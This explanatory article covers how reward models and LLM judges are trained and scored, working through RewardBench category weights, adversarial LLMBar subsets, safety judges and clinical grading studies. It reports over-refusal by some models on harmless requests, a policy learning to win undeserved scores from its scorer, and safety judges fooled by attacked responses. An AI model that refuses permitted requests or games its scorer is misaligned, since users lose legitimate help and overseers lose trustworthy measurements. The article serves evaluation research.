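# Testing reward models and LLM judges: accuracy by category and on adversarial subsets

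## What reward models and judges do, and how their accuracy is scored

Developers of large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chatbots, have to sort good responses from bad ones. There are too many for people to read, so developers use other models for much of the sorting. A reward model takes a prompt and a response and outputs a number, with higher numbers for better responses. An LLM judge is a language model that developers have prompted, or fine-tuned (trained further on examples), to grade a response or choose the better of two.

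In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use the scores to train a language model, called the policy, to produce higher-scoring responses. In best-of-N selection, they generate N responses and keep the one with the highest score. They also use the scores to filter training data and rank chatbots. A scorer's mistakes affect all of these results, and training can amplify them because the policy learns to produce responses that score highly, even when the scores are undeserved.

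Researchers therefore test the scorers themselves, usually on a benchmark where each prompt has two responses and a gold label recording which is better. The result is usually the percentage of cases in which the scorer's choice matches the gold label. How to interpret that percentage depends on the score expected from random guessing and on who decided the labels, both of which vary between benchmarks.

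### How a reward model learns its scores

A reward model starts as a copy of an existing language model, which normally ends in a layer that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers often replace that layer with one that outputs a single number, as Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) explain in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes the recipe that is still standard, which uses the number at the response's last token and discards the outputs at all earlier ones. In this recipe, annotators compare two responses to a prompt and label the one they prefer "chosen" and the other "rejected". The annotators may be people, a carefully prompted LLM, or both.

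Nobody tells the model what the number should be. The annotator only recorded that one response beat another, so training needs some link between scores and choices. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, supplies it:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two responses, $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $e$ is the base of natural logarithms. The left side is the probability that an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. In the original model, each item has a hidden positive strength, and its probability of winning is proportional to that strength. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) writes the strength as $e^r$, which gives the formula above and lets $r$ be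 any real number.

Suppose the model scores one response 2.0 and the other 1.0. The gap is 1.0, so the formula gives a probability of $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 0.73, that the annotator chose the first response. A gap of 3.0 would give 0.95. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice. If the annotator chose the first response, the loss is 0.31. If the annotator chose the second, the loss is 1.31 and the gradient on the two scores is nearly three times as large. In either case, training raises the chosen response's score and lowers the rejected one's.

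The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to both leaves the probability unchanged. A score of 2.0 therefore means nothing by itself, and comparing scores across different prompts isn't guaranteed to be meaningful either. Training also favors any feature that predicts the annotators' choices. If annotators tend to pick longer responses, the model can learn to score longer responses higher, because the formula doesn't distinguish length from substance.

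Models trained with direct preference optimization (DPO) can serve as reward models without learning to output a score. DPO trains the policy itself on chosen and rejected responses. Lambert and colleagues score a response by dividing the probability that the trained model assigns to it by the probability that the model assigned to it before DPO training, then taking the logarithm.

### Judges that grade and judges that compare

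An LLM judge writes its verdict as text, so it needs no special output layer. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the two main forms. A grading judge gets a question and one answer and scores the answer, for instance out of ten. A comparing judge gets a question and two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. Either can also be given a reference solution to check against.

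Comparison takes many more judgments than grading when there are many chatbots. Ten chatbots make 45 pairs per question but need only ten grades. However, grades can miss small differences, and they are likely to shift more than comparisons when the judge model changes. The two methods still largely agree when neither gives a tie. On the first turn of MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's grades and comparisons agreed on the winner in 97% of cases without ties, and in 70% when ties were included.

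The order of the responses can influence a comparing judge, which reads one before the other, but not a reward model or a grading judge, which processes one response at a time. To measure this effect, Zheng and colleagues generated two similar answers to each question with the same model and showed each pair to the judges in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times for 65% of the pairs. Claude-v1 did so for 24%, and for 75% it favoured whichever answer came first. These models are from 2023, and the test was deliberately hard, with answers that even people sometimes could not tell apart. But any judge that reads two answers in sequence could have the problem, so careful testers run a comparing judge on every pair in both orders.

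### Pairwise accuracy and the chance level

For a reward model, pairwise accuracy is

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\, r(x_i, y_i^{+}) > r(x_i, y_i^{-}) \,\right]$$

where $n$ is the number of pairs, $x_i$ is the prompt of pair $i$, $y_i^{+}$ is the response that the gold label marks as better, $y_i^{-}$ is the other one, and the bracket counts as 1 when the inequality holds and 0 when it does not. For a comparing judge, "the judge picks $y_i^{+}$" takes the place of the inequality. RewardBench, the benchmark that Lambert and colleagues introduced, works this way, and a guesser would score 50% on it.

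For most prompts in RewardBench's successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), the scorer sees one right response and three wrong ones, and earns credit only if it ranks the right one first. Random guessing on these prompts yields 25%. Both benchmarks' formats remain in use, and *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) reports results on each, but their percentages are not interchangeable. If a reward model won each of three independent comparisons 90% of the time, it would win all three only 73% of the time. Real comparisons share the right response's score, so the drop would usually be smaller. *RewardBench 2* reports that models score about 20 points lower on average on the new benchmark. Some of that difference would come from the format even if the responses were no harder to tell apart.

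When a judge compares each pair in both orders, its two verdicts can contradict each other, and the way these contradictions are scored also changes the accuracy expected by chance. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLMBar, a benchmark of 419 pairs in which one response follows the instruction and the other does not. It averages accuracy over the two orders, so a judge that guesses at random and one that always picks the first response both score 50%. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter rule. A judge must pick the correct response in at least one order and must not pick the wrong one in either, so contradictions and double ties both count as errors. Under this rule, a judge that always picks the first response scores 0%, and one that guesses at random, independently in each order, scores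 25%, although Tan and colleagues put the baseline for random guessing at 50%.

A low score under the strict rule can come from frequent ties rather than a preference for wrong answers. PandaLM, a fine-tuned judge, scored 13% on JudgeBench, where it declared a tie in 479 of its 700 verdicts.

If every error is a real choice of the worse response, a score far below chance means that the scorer systematically prefers the worse responses in the pairs tested. A scorer with no relevant information would score near 50%. In *AlpacaFarm*, a simulator of human feedback, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) released a reward model trained on preferences supplied by LLMs. Zeng and colleagues ran it on 134 LLMBar pairs in which the worse response tends to be a polished answer to a slightly different instruction. It agreed with the gold label on 24 pairs (17.9%). Random choices on 134 pairs would rarely score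 below 40% or above 60%.

Reversing all of that model's verdicts would raise its score to 82%, so it was clearly responding to some real difference between the responses, but in the wrong direction. That difference was most likely the polish of the worse responses. On 100 LLMBar pairs that came from existing preference data, the same model scored 68%. A tester who saw only those pairs would have called it mediocre and missed the systematic preference for the wrong answer.

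### Where gold labels come from

All of this assumes that the gold label is correct. The cheapest source of labels is crowd preference, where people look at two responses and pick one. Dubois and colleagues recruited 34 crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and kept the 16 who agreed with the researchers' own choices more than 70% of the time. Even among these, a single worker matched the majority vote of three others on only 66% of the pairs. The workers also tended to prefer longer responses, which may well have made the output longer. When the researchers used a reward model to pick the best of 16 responses, the average length rose from 278 characters to 570.

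A second source is agreement among experts. Zeng and colleagues discarded or rewrote pairs in which neither response was objectively better at following the instruction, then gave 80 of the remaining pairs to colleagues who had not helped build the set. Two people labelled each pair, and they agreed on 94% of the pairs. Zeng and colleagues compare this with 66% agreement in AlpacaFarm and 63% in MT-Bench to show how subjective earlier labels had been. They give the chance level for both as 50%.

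That baseline is wrong for MT-Bench because the 63% includes ties as a third possible verdict, for which Zheng and colleagues give a chance level of 33%. With ties left out, their human labellers, mostly graduate students, agreed 81% of the time. The last column below rescales each figure so that chance is 0 and perfect agreement is 100.

| Benchmark | Who agreed with whom | Agreement | Chance level | Rescaled |
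|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm | One crowdworker with the majority of three others | 66% | 50% | 32 |
| MT-Bench, ties counted | Two human labellers | 63% | 33% | 45 |
| MT-Bench, ties left out | Two human labellers | 81% | 50% | 62 |
| LLMBar | Two experts, on 80 pairs | 94% | 50% | 88 |

The contrast remains after the correction, but for MT-Bench it is smaller than in the raw numbers. When two competent readers prefer different responses, the gold label reflects one reader's taste, and a judge that "fails" on that pair may simply have different taste. Lambert and colleagues note that disagreement among annotators caps accuracy on several older preference test sets at between 60% and 70%, so a reward model that scores 68% on one of them may have no room to improve.

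Low agreement among human judges is an old problem in this field. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the researchers chose the same best response out of four only about 60% of the time. They agreed with their hired labellers 38% of the time on one task and 46% on another. They warned that if the same labellers both train and evaluate a model, a good result shows only that the model fits those labellers, not that their judgements capture what matters.

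The third source uses questions with checkable answers, so it doesn't rely on opinion. Tan and colleagues took exam questions, logic puzzles, competition mathematics and programming problems, sampled several responses to each from a single model, and paired a correct response with an incorrect one. They argue that crowdworkers cannot check hard answers and will choose what sounds plausible instead. Automatic checkers also make mistakes. One response named the right muscle in an anatomy question but typed the option letter as "IIIIi" where the instructions called for "IIIII", and the checker rejected it. The researchers therefore had a second model check the exam, puzzle and mathematics responses, and dropped any on which the two checks disagreed.

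Many requests people make of a chatbot have no answer key, so broad benchmarks take their labels from several sources. In RewardBench 2, small programs verify the labels for precise instruction following, while the factuality labels require two LLMs to reach the same verdict independently. A judge built on a similar LLM might make the same mistakes as those two, which would inflate its factuality score.

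### Reliability and validity

A scorer is reliable if its verdict stays the same when something irrelevant changes, such as the order of the responses. It is valid if its verdict reflects their quality. A judge that always picks the longer response is perfectly reliable when the order is swapped, but its accuracy is zero on pairs where the longer response is worse.

Real models come close to this. Zeng and colleagues also tested SteamSHP-flan-t5-xl, a model trained to choose between two responses, on the same 134 pairs. It picked the same response in both orders on 94.0% of pairs, a measure called positional agreement, but its accuracy was 23.1%. A reward model has perfect positional agreement by construction, including the one that scored 17.9%.

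Poor reliability limits accuracy. Suppose a judge must pick one of two responses, and it picks the same one in both orders on a share $a$ of the pairs. On each remaining pair it is right once and wrong once, so its accuracy averaged over both orders cannot exceed $a + (1-a)/2$. When Zeng and colleagues prompted Falcon-180B-Chat to reason before its verdict, its positional agreement ($a$) was 12%, which caps its accuracy at 56%. A judge with 100% agreement can still have any accuracy, because it can be consistently wrong.

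For the same reason, a change that improves one property may not improve the other. Zheng and colleagues raised GPT-4's consistency from 65.0% to 77.5% by putting a few worked judgements in its prompt, but cautioned that high consistency need not mean high accuracy. Results on LLMBar support this caution. One prompting method had GPT-4 judge each pair in both orders, writing out its reasoning, and then reconcile the two verdicts if they differed. Compared with a plain prompt containing the same general rules, this method raised average positional agreement from 91.8% to 97.5%, while average accuracy went from 83.7% to 83.0%.

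## How an overall score hides a failing category

An accuracy score depends on the pairs in the benchmark as well as on the judge. Most benchmarks mix several categories of pairs, for instance chat questions, programming problems and dangerous requests, and report an average over all of them. With $K$ categories, the overall accuracy is

$$A = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k A_k, \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k = 1$$

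where $A_k$ is the accuracy in category $k$ and $w_k$ is that category's weight. If every pair counts equally, the weight is the category's share of the pairs, $n_k/n$. Designers can also set the weights by hand.

Suppose a judge is right on 95% of the pairs in a category that makes up nine tenths of a benchmark, and on 20% of the pairs in the remaining tenth. Its overall accuracy is 87.5%, which looks respectable even though the judge does worse than random guessing on the smaller category. A drop of 10 points in one category lowers the overall score by only $10w_k$ points, where $w_k$ is that category's share of the benchmark, so a small category can fail badly without changing the overall score much. The category accuracies also can't be recovered from the overall score, because many different combinations of them produce the same score.

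### How RewardBench combines its categories

RewardBench (Lambert et al., 2024) is a good worked example because it reports enough counts and accuracies for anyone to redo the calculations. Its models are old, but the arithmetic applies to any benchmark with categories.

Its 2,985 pairs fall into 23 subsets, which form four main categories:

- Chat has pairs with a large gap in quality, such as a GPT-4 Turbo answer against one from Alpaca 7B (a much weaker model), or an MT-Bench answer rated 10 against one rated 1.
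- Chat Hard has MT-Bench pairs with close ratings, plus all 419 pairs from LLMBar. Of those, 319 are adversarial, meaning that the worse response has features likely to attract a careless judge.
- Safety has pairs in which one response refuses the request and the other complies.
- Reasoning has correct code against buggy code in six programming languages, and reference solutions to mathematics problems against wrong ones from a model.

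A fifth category, Prior Sets, consists of test data from four older preference datasets.

Every pair counts equally within Chat, Chat Hard and Safety. Mathematics and code each make up half the Reasoning score, so each of the 447 mathematics pairs counts 2.2 times as much as each of the 984 code pairs. The four datasets in Prior Sets count equally, whatever their size. The final score gives the four main categories equal weight and Prior Sets half the weight of each. Lambert and colleagues justify the lower weight by saying that the older data is noisy and lacks clearly defined tasks.

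| Category | Subsets | Pairs | Weight in final score | Starling-RM-34B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 5 | 358 | 22.2% | 96.9 |
| Chat Hard | 6 | 456 | 22.2% | 57.2 |
| Safety | 5 | 740 | 22.2% | 88.2 |
| Reasoning | 7 | 1,431 | 22.2% | 88.5 |
| Prior Sets | 4 | 17,154 | 11.1% | 71.4 |

If every pair counted equally, Prior Sets would supply 85% of the score, and most of that would come from a single dataset of summaries. Weighting the categories equally avoids this, but it makes a Chat pair count four times as much as the average Reasoning pair.

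Some models have no result for Prior Sets, the half-weighted category, so their final score is the average of the other four. This usually raises the score, because most models do worse on Prior Sets than elsewhere. The judge prometheus-8x7b-v2.0, which has no Prior Sets result, has a final score of 75.3, just ahead of Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct at 74.7. On the other four categories, Mixtral averages 77.8 and Prometheus 75.3.

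### One reward model, level by level

The last column of the table belongs to Starling-RM-34B, a reward model based on the Yi 34B language model. It ranked fifth among the open models that Lambert and colleagues tested. Its final score is

$$\frac{96.9 + 57.2 + 88.2 + 88.5 + 0.5 \times 71.4}{4.5} = 81.4$$

The overall score of 81.4 hides the fact that one of the five category scores behind it is not far above guessing. The 96.9 on Chat does little to tell models apart, since 18 of the 20 best open models score above 90 there. Chat therefore adds nearly the same amount to almost every model's overall score. On Chat Hard, the same 20 models range from 47.1 to 76.8. As a measure of skill at judging chat, 81.4 mostly reflects how easy the Chat pairs are.

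Chat Hard is also an average, and splitting it shows a much larger gap. Starling scores 91.0 on LLMBar Natural, whose pairs come from existing preference data. On LLMBar Neighbor, whose worse responses tend to be good answers to a slightly different instruction, it scores 31.3, or 42 of 134 pairs, where random guessing would average 67. So Starling has an overall score of 81.4 even though it ranks the worse response higher on most Neighbor pairs.

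Starling's low accuracy on Neighbor barely shows in its final score because the subset has little weight. Neighbor makes up 134 of the 456 Chat Hard pairs, and Chat Hard makes up 22.2% of the final score, so Neighbor counts for about 6.5% of the total. Random guessing on those pairs would have raised Starling's final score by 1.2 points, and even a perfect result would have raised it only from 81.4 to 85.9.

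The published percentages are precise enough to recover how many pairs a model got right in each subset. Here are the counts for Starling and three other models: SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, a chat model from Upstage; UltraRM-13b, a reward model; and tulu-2-dpo-13b, a chat model the Allen Institute for AI trained with DPO.

| Chat Hard subset | Pairs | Starling-RM-34B | SOLAR-10.7B | UltraRM-13b | tulu-2-dpo-13b |
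|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench Hard | 37 | 34 | 22 | 32 | 26 |
| LLMBar Natural | 100 | 91 | 75 | 85 | 75 |
| LLMBar Neighbor | 134 | 42 | 108 | 65 | 96 |
| LLMBar GPTInst | 92 | 36 | 53 | 40 | 23 |
| LLMBar GPTOut | 47 | 36 | 24 | 25 | 24 |
| LLMBar Manual | 46 | 22 | 31 | 20 | 22 |
| All | 456 | 261 | 313 | 267 | 266 |
| Accuracy, every pair equal | | 57.2% | 68.6% | 58.6% | 58.3% |
| Accuracy, every subset equal | | 63.0% | 65.2% | 60.0% | 56.8% |

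Starling judged 261 of 456 pairs correctly, which gives the published 57.2%. If the six subsets counted equally, the same verdicts would give 63.0%, because Neighbor, Starling's worst subset, is also the largest. Its score of 91.9% on the tiny MT-Bench Hard subset would then carry as much weight as its failure on Neighbor. Both averages are valid. Counting pairs equally measures how often the model is right on this collection, which has 134 Neighbor pairs only because LLMBar kept that many.

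### Rankings that depend on the mix

Which of two models scores higher can also depend on the weights. SOLAR beats Starling on Chat Hard by 11.4 points when every pair is weighted equally, but by only 2.2 points when every subset is weighted equally. Starling scores higher on the whole benchmark, 81.4 to 74.0.

The Chat Hard score combines results on 319 adversarial pairs and 137 ordinary ones. SOLAR does about equally well on both kinds, picking the better response in 216 of the adversarial pairs (67.7%) and 97 of the ordinary pairs (70.8%). Starling gets 125 of the ordinary pairs right (91.2%) but only 136 of the adversarial pairs (42.6%), which is worse than chance.

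Let $p$ be the share of adversarial pairs in some new test set. If each model keeps its accuracy on each kind, the two tie when

$$0.677p + 0.708(1-p) = 0.426p + 0.912(1-p)$$

which gives $p \approx 0.45$. Both models would then score about 69%. In Chat Hard the share is 70%, so SOLAR wins. In a test set with 20% adversarial pairs, Starling would win by 81.5% to 70.2%, with no change in either model. A leaderboard that reports only the total has settled the question of which model is better by deciding how many adversarial pairs to include.

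A near tie can be just as misleading, because two models with almost the same score can make different mistakes. UltraRM-13b and tulu-2-dpo-13b score 58.6 and 58.3 on Chat Hard, a difference of one pair in 456. But tulu gets 31 more pairs right than UltraRM on Neighbor and 17 fewer on GPTInst. Like Neighbor, GPTInst pairs a response to the right instruction with a response to a similar one, but GPT-4 wrote the similar instruction. Tulu gets only 23 of the 92 GPTInst pairs right, which means it usually picks the worse response, while UltraRM gets 40, which is close to guessing.

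The failing category can also be one that should be easy. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat, a chat model from Alibaba that can serve as a DPO reward model, scores 70.2 on Chat Hard, higher than 19 of the 20 best open models. It scores 89.6 on Reasoning but only 57.3 on Chat, where the responses being compared differ widely in quality. From its overall score of 69.8, a reader would expect mediocre results in every category.

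### Categories with opposite right answers

In safety tests, the better response is a refusal when someone asks for help with a dangerous act, and an answer when someone asks how to kill an enemy in a video game. A judge that always prefers the refusal will be right on every request of the first kind and wrong on every request of the second. If one category contains both kinds, the judge's average score mostly reflects how many of each the designers included.

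In RewardBench's Safety category, 490 pairs call for a refusal and 250 for an answer. A rule that ignores the request and always picks the refusal would score 66.2%, while one that always picks the answer would score 33.8%. RM-Bench, the reward-model benchmark that the video-game example comes from, avoids this problem by putting the two kinds of prompt in separate categories. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes one category with 284 prompts that call for refusal and another with 157 that only look alarming. If they were merged, the always-refuse rule would score 64.4%.

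Lambert and colleagues found that some real models get both kinds of request right, some lean towards refusal, and some lean towards compliance. The table shows one model of each type. The figures for all should-refuse pairs, the pooled accuracy and the mean are calculated from the subset results. The mean gives the two kinds of request equal weight, so any fixed rule scores 50%.

| Model or rule | Dangerous requests (100) | All should-refuse (490) | Should-respond (250) | Pooled | Mean of the two kinds |
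|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 93.0 | 92.2 | 87.2 | 90.5 | 89.7 |
| Qwen1.5-14B-Chat | 93.0 | 86.3 | 41.6 | 71.2 | 64.0 |
| UltraRM-13b | 18.0 | 39.2 | 94.8 | 58.0 | 67.0 |
| Always prefer refusal | 100 | 100 | 0 | 66.2 | 50.0 |

ArmoRM and Qwen have identical scores on dangerous requests, so those scores don't reveal that Qwen also usually prefers a refusal when a harmless request contains alarming words. UltraRM has the opposite problem. It prefers the answer to the refusal on 94.8% of harmless requests, but also on 82% of dangerous ones. Lambert and colleagues attribute this pattern to training for helpfulness without a strong notion of safety.

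Qwen scores 13 points higher than UltraRM when the pairs are pooled, but 3 points lower with equal weights. The Safety score therefore ranks these two models mostly by whether they favor refusing or complying. Favoring refusal raises the pooled score because the benchmark has about twice as many pairs in which refusal is the correct choice. Qwen's pooled score is only 5 points higher than that of a rule that never reads the request.

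The Safety averages in the RewardBench paper (Lambert et al.) lean further in this direction, apparently because of an error. The paper reports 76.3 for Qwen and 54.3 for UltraRM, but the subset sizes it lists give 71.2 and 58.0. Swapping the sizes of two subsets reproduces the reported averages. Both subsets come from XSTest, a set of prompts for detecting excessive refusal, and the paper lists 154 pairs that call for refusal and 250 that call for an answer. The individual accuracies fit the listed sizes. Qwen's 80.5% on the should-refuse subset, for example, is 124 of 154, and no whole number of pairs out of 250 rounds to it. The error is therefore most likely in the weights used for the averages.

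The slip has little effect on some models, such as Starling, whose overall score changes by 0.1 points. But it raises the Safety score of stablelm-2-12b-chat from 78.1 to 82.6 and lowers that of tulu-2-dpo-70b from 84.5 to 83.9, which shrinks the gap between them from 6.4 points to 1.3. StableLM gains because it refuses too readily, getting 89.0% of the should-refuse pairs right but only 56.8% of the should-respond pairs.

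An overall score can also hide a large difference in safety between two versions of the same model. According to Lambert and colleagues, zephyr-7b-alpha and zephyr-7b-beta differ only in how their developers filtered one preference dataset. Beta's overall score is 1.6 points lower (71.8 against 73.4), which a developer might well accept, but its reported Safety score is 13.3 points lower. Gains of 3.7 points on Chat and 2.8 on Reasoning offset about half of that loss, and the rest has less effect on the overall score because Safety has a weight of 22.2%.

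### Do newer judges still have failing categories?

All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and judges have improved a lot since. On some tasks, recent judges make so few errors that an overall score seems safe to rely on. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten recent models mark 600 answers to very difficult exam questions as correct or incorrect, with the reference answer provided. They tested each model with three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 60 judge designs. Average accuracy was 96.5%, and the worst design reached 92.7%.

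Most of the answers were easy to mark, and all 60 designs gave the same verdict on 429 of them. Every design scores 100% on those 429 by construction, because Vaugrante and Hagendorff used the majority verdict as the gold label wherever at least 90% of designs agreed. All the measured errors therefore come from the other 171 answers, where average accuracy works out at about 88%. On the 47 most disputed answers, which they labelled by hand, it was about 64%. The true overall accuracy could be lower than 96.5%, since a mistake shared by nearly all the designs would count as correct, although having the reference answer probably makes such mistakes rare.

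As with refusals, the judges' errors ran in opposite directions. On the 124 answers where at least 90% of designs agreed but not all did, every error by GPT-5.5 rejected a correct answer and every error by Gemini 3.7 Flash accepted a wrong one. So although the two judges were nearly equally accurate, GPT-5.5 would lower a tested model's exam score and Gemini 3.7 Flash would raise it. Gemini 3.7 Flash was marking answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, so Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that it may favour output from its own provider. Longer prompts also made judges stricter. The share of errors that accepted a wrong answer fell from 81.3% with the shortest prompt to 52.4% with the longest, while accuracy hardly changed.

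#### Safety judges under attack

Safety judges label individual responses as harmful or harmless, and researchers use them to count how often an attack gets a model to comply with a harmful request. Developers had validated these judges on fixed test sets, where the judges agreed closely with people. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tests four of them on responses that four open-weight models gave under five kinds of attack. People rated 6,642 responses for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted ratings of 3 or higher as harmful. To compare attacks and models, they balanced the sample so that half the responses were harmful and guessing would score 50%.

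The paper reports average accuracy as 57% in its text and 53% in a figure caption. Accuracy varied with the attack, the model under attack and the type of harm, and these factors interacted. On responses to unmodified requests, one judge's accuracy was 45% for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. A ranking of attacks by difficulty for the judge would therefore not carry over from one attacked model to another.

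Accuracy varied most between individual requests. The researchers started with 100 harmful requests, and when they kept only the 41 on which judges did best, average accuracy rose to 70%. Some of that rise is luck, because they chose the 41 using the same accuracies they then averaged. Still, if the requests count about equally, accuracy on the other 59 must average below 50%. Combining the judges did not fix this, because on several requests they were nearly unanimous and mostly wrong.

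The "coin flip" in the title means that the four judges were right about half the time on a selected set of responses, not on everything a safety judge sees. People labelled only responses that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, since nearly everything else was an obvious refusal. This leaves out the easy cases, on which the four judges would presumably have done well, and favours responses that tend to fool judges. People rated 5,205 of the 6,642 flagged responses as harmless. (The paper prints the matching percentages the wrong way round.) Agreement was high on ordinary test sets because they contain few cases of this kind, but researchers who measure attacks work with many.

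#### Clinical answers in Rwanda

A category can also be a criterion on which a judge grades every response. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) compared how five LLM judges and six Rwandan clinicians graded answers to community health workers' questions, using eleven criteria and a scale of 1 to 5. Two clinicians graded each answer independently, then discussed any scores more than one point apart until the gap was one point or less.

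Williams and colleagues counted a judge as equivalent to the clinicians on a criterion if their statistical model gave at least a 95% probability that the judge's expected score was within 0.2 points of the clinicians'. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, met this standard on four of the eleven criteria. MedGemma met it on three, GPT-5 on two (the paper's discussion gives one), Gemini 2.5 Pro on one and GPT-OSS on none.

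Claude looks much better than that when all criteria are pooled. Its odds of giving a higher score than the clinicians were 0.88 to 1, with a 95% interval from 0.71 to 1.08. This narrowly misses the researchers' standard for equivalence, which required the whole interval to lie between 0.80 and 1.25. Claude was a little too harsh on some criteria and a little too lenient on others, and pooling partly cancels these errors. GPT-5 was too harsh on eight criteria and Gemini was too lenient on eight. Their errors didn't cancel in this way, so they were visible in the pooled figures.

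Every judge failed on the criterion for potential demographic bias, giving nearly every answer a perfect score when the clinicians did not. A judge that gives every answer the same score provides no information, even if its average is close to the human average. The judges did not fail in this way on a related criterion, whether the answer took account of local conditions in Rwanda. They were also better at noticing missing information than irrelevant information, and a single criterion for "completeness" would have combined the two.

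Williams and colleagues also tried averaging the judges' scores into "juries". The best jury, with weights fitted to the clinicians' scores, matched the clinicians on five criteria, and a jury with equal weights matched them on one. When the questions and answers were in Kinyarwanda rather than English, MedGemma's scores were 0.24 points further from the clinicians' and GPT-5's were 0.12 points further, while GPT-OSS's were closer.

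This study measures agreement with clinicians, and Williams and colleagues accept that a judge that disagrees with them may sometimes be right. The judges were 2025 models with a simple prompt, so a better prompt or a newer model might match the clinicians on more criteria. Judges have done far better in other medical evaluations, such as OpenAI's HealthBench, where GPT-4.1 matched physicians on all 34 criteria. But there the judge only had to say whether an answer met a specific requirement that a doctor had written for that case, such as naming the right dose, which is much easier than grading "potential for harm" from 1 to 5. This is some evidence that whether a category counts as failing depends on how the designers word the criterion.

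An overall agreement rate between two judges can also hide categories where they rarely agree. *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (2026) used a judge to sort the reasoning of compressed language models into types of failure, then ran a second LLM judge on 600 of the outputs. The two judges agreed on 71.3% of outputs overall and 90.3% in the "no failure" category, but only 7.7% for unnecessary computation after the right answer and 0% for a small early error that spreads unnoticed. Two people who labelled outputs by hand had agreed closely, so the definitions were probably clear enough. Agreement doesn't measure accuracy, but when two judges never agree on a category, at least one must be unreliable there. The paper therefore treats its results on those two types as less certain.

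### Choosing weights for a purpose

A fair objection to reporting results only by category is that a developer still has to choose one judge, and a table of 23 accuracies doesn't determine which. Any choice weights the categories somehow. Even a developer who glances over the table and picks a favourite is giving some categories more importance than others. Lambert and colleagues therefore created a single RewardBench score to weigh the different aspects of performance reasonably.

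Reasonable weights depend on the use. A developer can recompute the total from the benchmark's category accuracies, weighting each category by its share of the requests the judge will face. A category that won't come up should get zero weight. Lambert and colleagues note, for example, that some chatbots have a separate model that blocks unsafe output, so a reward model for such a system needn't be good at safety. They recommend testing each component on the categories it controls.

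These choices still matter on RewardBench 2, which *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) uses to compare ways of improving LLM judges. Malik and colleagues give its six categories equal weight, although they range from 102 to 495 prompts. On their 2025 list, Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 79.5 and the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B scores 78.4. Weighting the categories by number of prompts reverses the order, with Gemini at 80.4 and Skywork at 84.4.

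The same happens when a category is left out. One of the six, called Ties, tests whether a model treats equally correct answers alike, and its score is not a plain accuracy. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* lists only the other five. Without Ties, the Skywork model would move from sixth to third on the 2025 list.

Neither set of weights necessarily suits a particular user. Gemini scores 89.8 on mathematics, compared with 77.0 for the Skywork model. On Focus, which tests whether a response stays on topic, Gemini scores 80.5 and the Skywork model 96.4. For someone who makes only these two kinds of request, Gemini would be the better choice if more than about 55% of them are mathematics. This assumes that the user's mathematics requests resemble the benchmark's and that the user needs a judge to pick the best of four responses. Changing the weights also can't show whether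 accuracy in a category predicts how well a policy performs after training.

Even with well-chosen weights, an average lets strength in one category make up for failure in another. That is fine when errors in both categories do about the same harm, but not when a judge will filter answers to dangerous requests, where no amount of skill at chat makes up for UltraRM's 18.0% accuracy. Top models have weak categories too. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, first on the 2025 RewardBench 2 list with 84.1, scores 66.3 on following precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u".

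A developer who can't accept such a trade can set a minimum for each important category and use the weighted score only to rank the models that pass. With a minimum of 80% on both should-refuse and should-respond pairs, ArmoRM, Starling and tulu-2-dpo-70b pass, and UltraRM, Qwen1.5-14B-Chat and StableLM fail, whatever the weights. The minimums have to apply to groups large enough to measure reliably. RewardBench's smallest subset has 28 pairs, so a single verdict changes its accuracy by 3.6 points.

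## How adversarial subsets are built

Neighbor, the subset on which Starling usually ranked the worse response higher, comes from LLMBar. Zeng and colleagues built it and three other adversarial subsets to catch judges that reward good presentation over doing what the user asked. A low score on such a subset may not prove that a judge relies on surface cues, because of some details of how the researchers made the pairs.

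### The Natural pairs

LLMBar has 100 Natural pairs and 319 Adversarial ones. The Natural pairs come from AlpacaFarm and LLMEval², which combines 15 older preference datasets. Many of the original pairs had no real winner. In one, the instruction was to write a question with a yes-or-no answer. One response asked whether the user had eaten lunch and the other whether the user had attended a meeting. AlpacaFarm's label preferred the lunch question.

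Zeng and colleagues discarded pairs like this and repaired others. One instruction ambiguously asked for an inverted version of "The trees were covered with snow". They changed it to ask for a syntactic inversion, kept a response that negated the sentence, and replaced the other with "Covered with snow were the trees". The Natural pairs are therefore cleaner than ordinary preference data, and a judge will probably score higher on them than on the raw datasets.

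### Four recipes for a tempting wrong response

The researchers took instructions for the adversarial pairs from Alpaca, OpenAssistant and ShareGPT, three datasets that developers use to train chatbots. Unless a recipe specifies otherwise, the better response is either the dataset's own answer or the output of an instruction-tuned LLaMA-7B, a small model from 2023.

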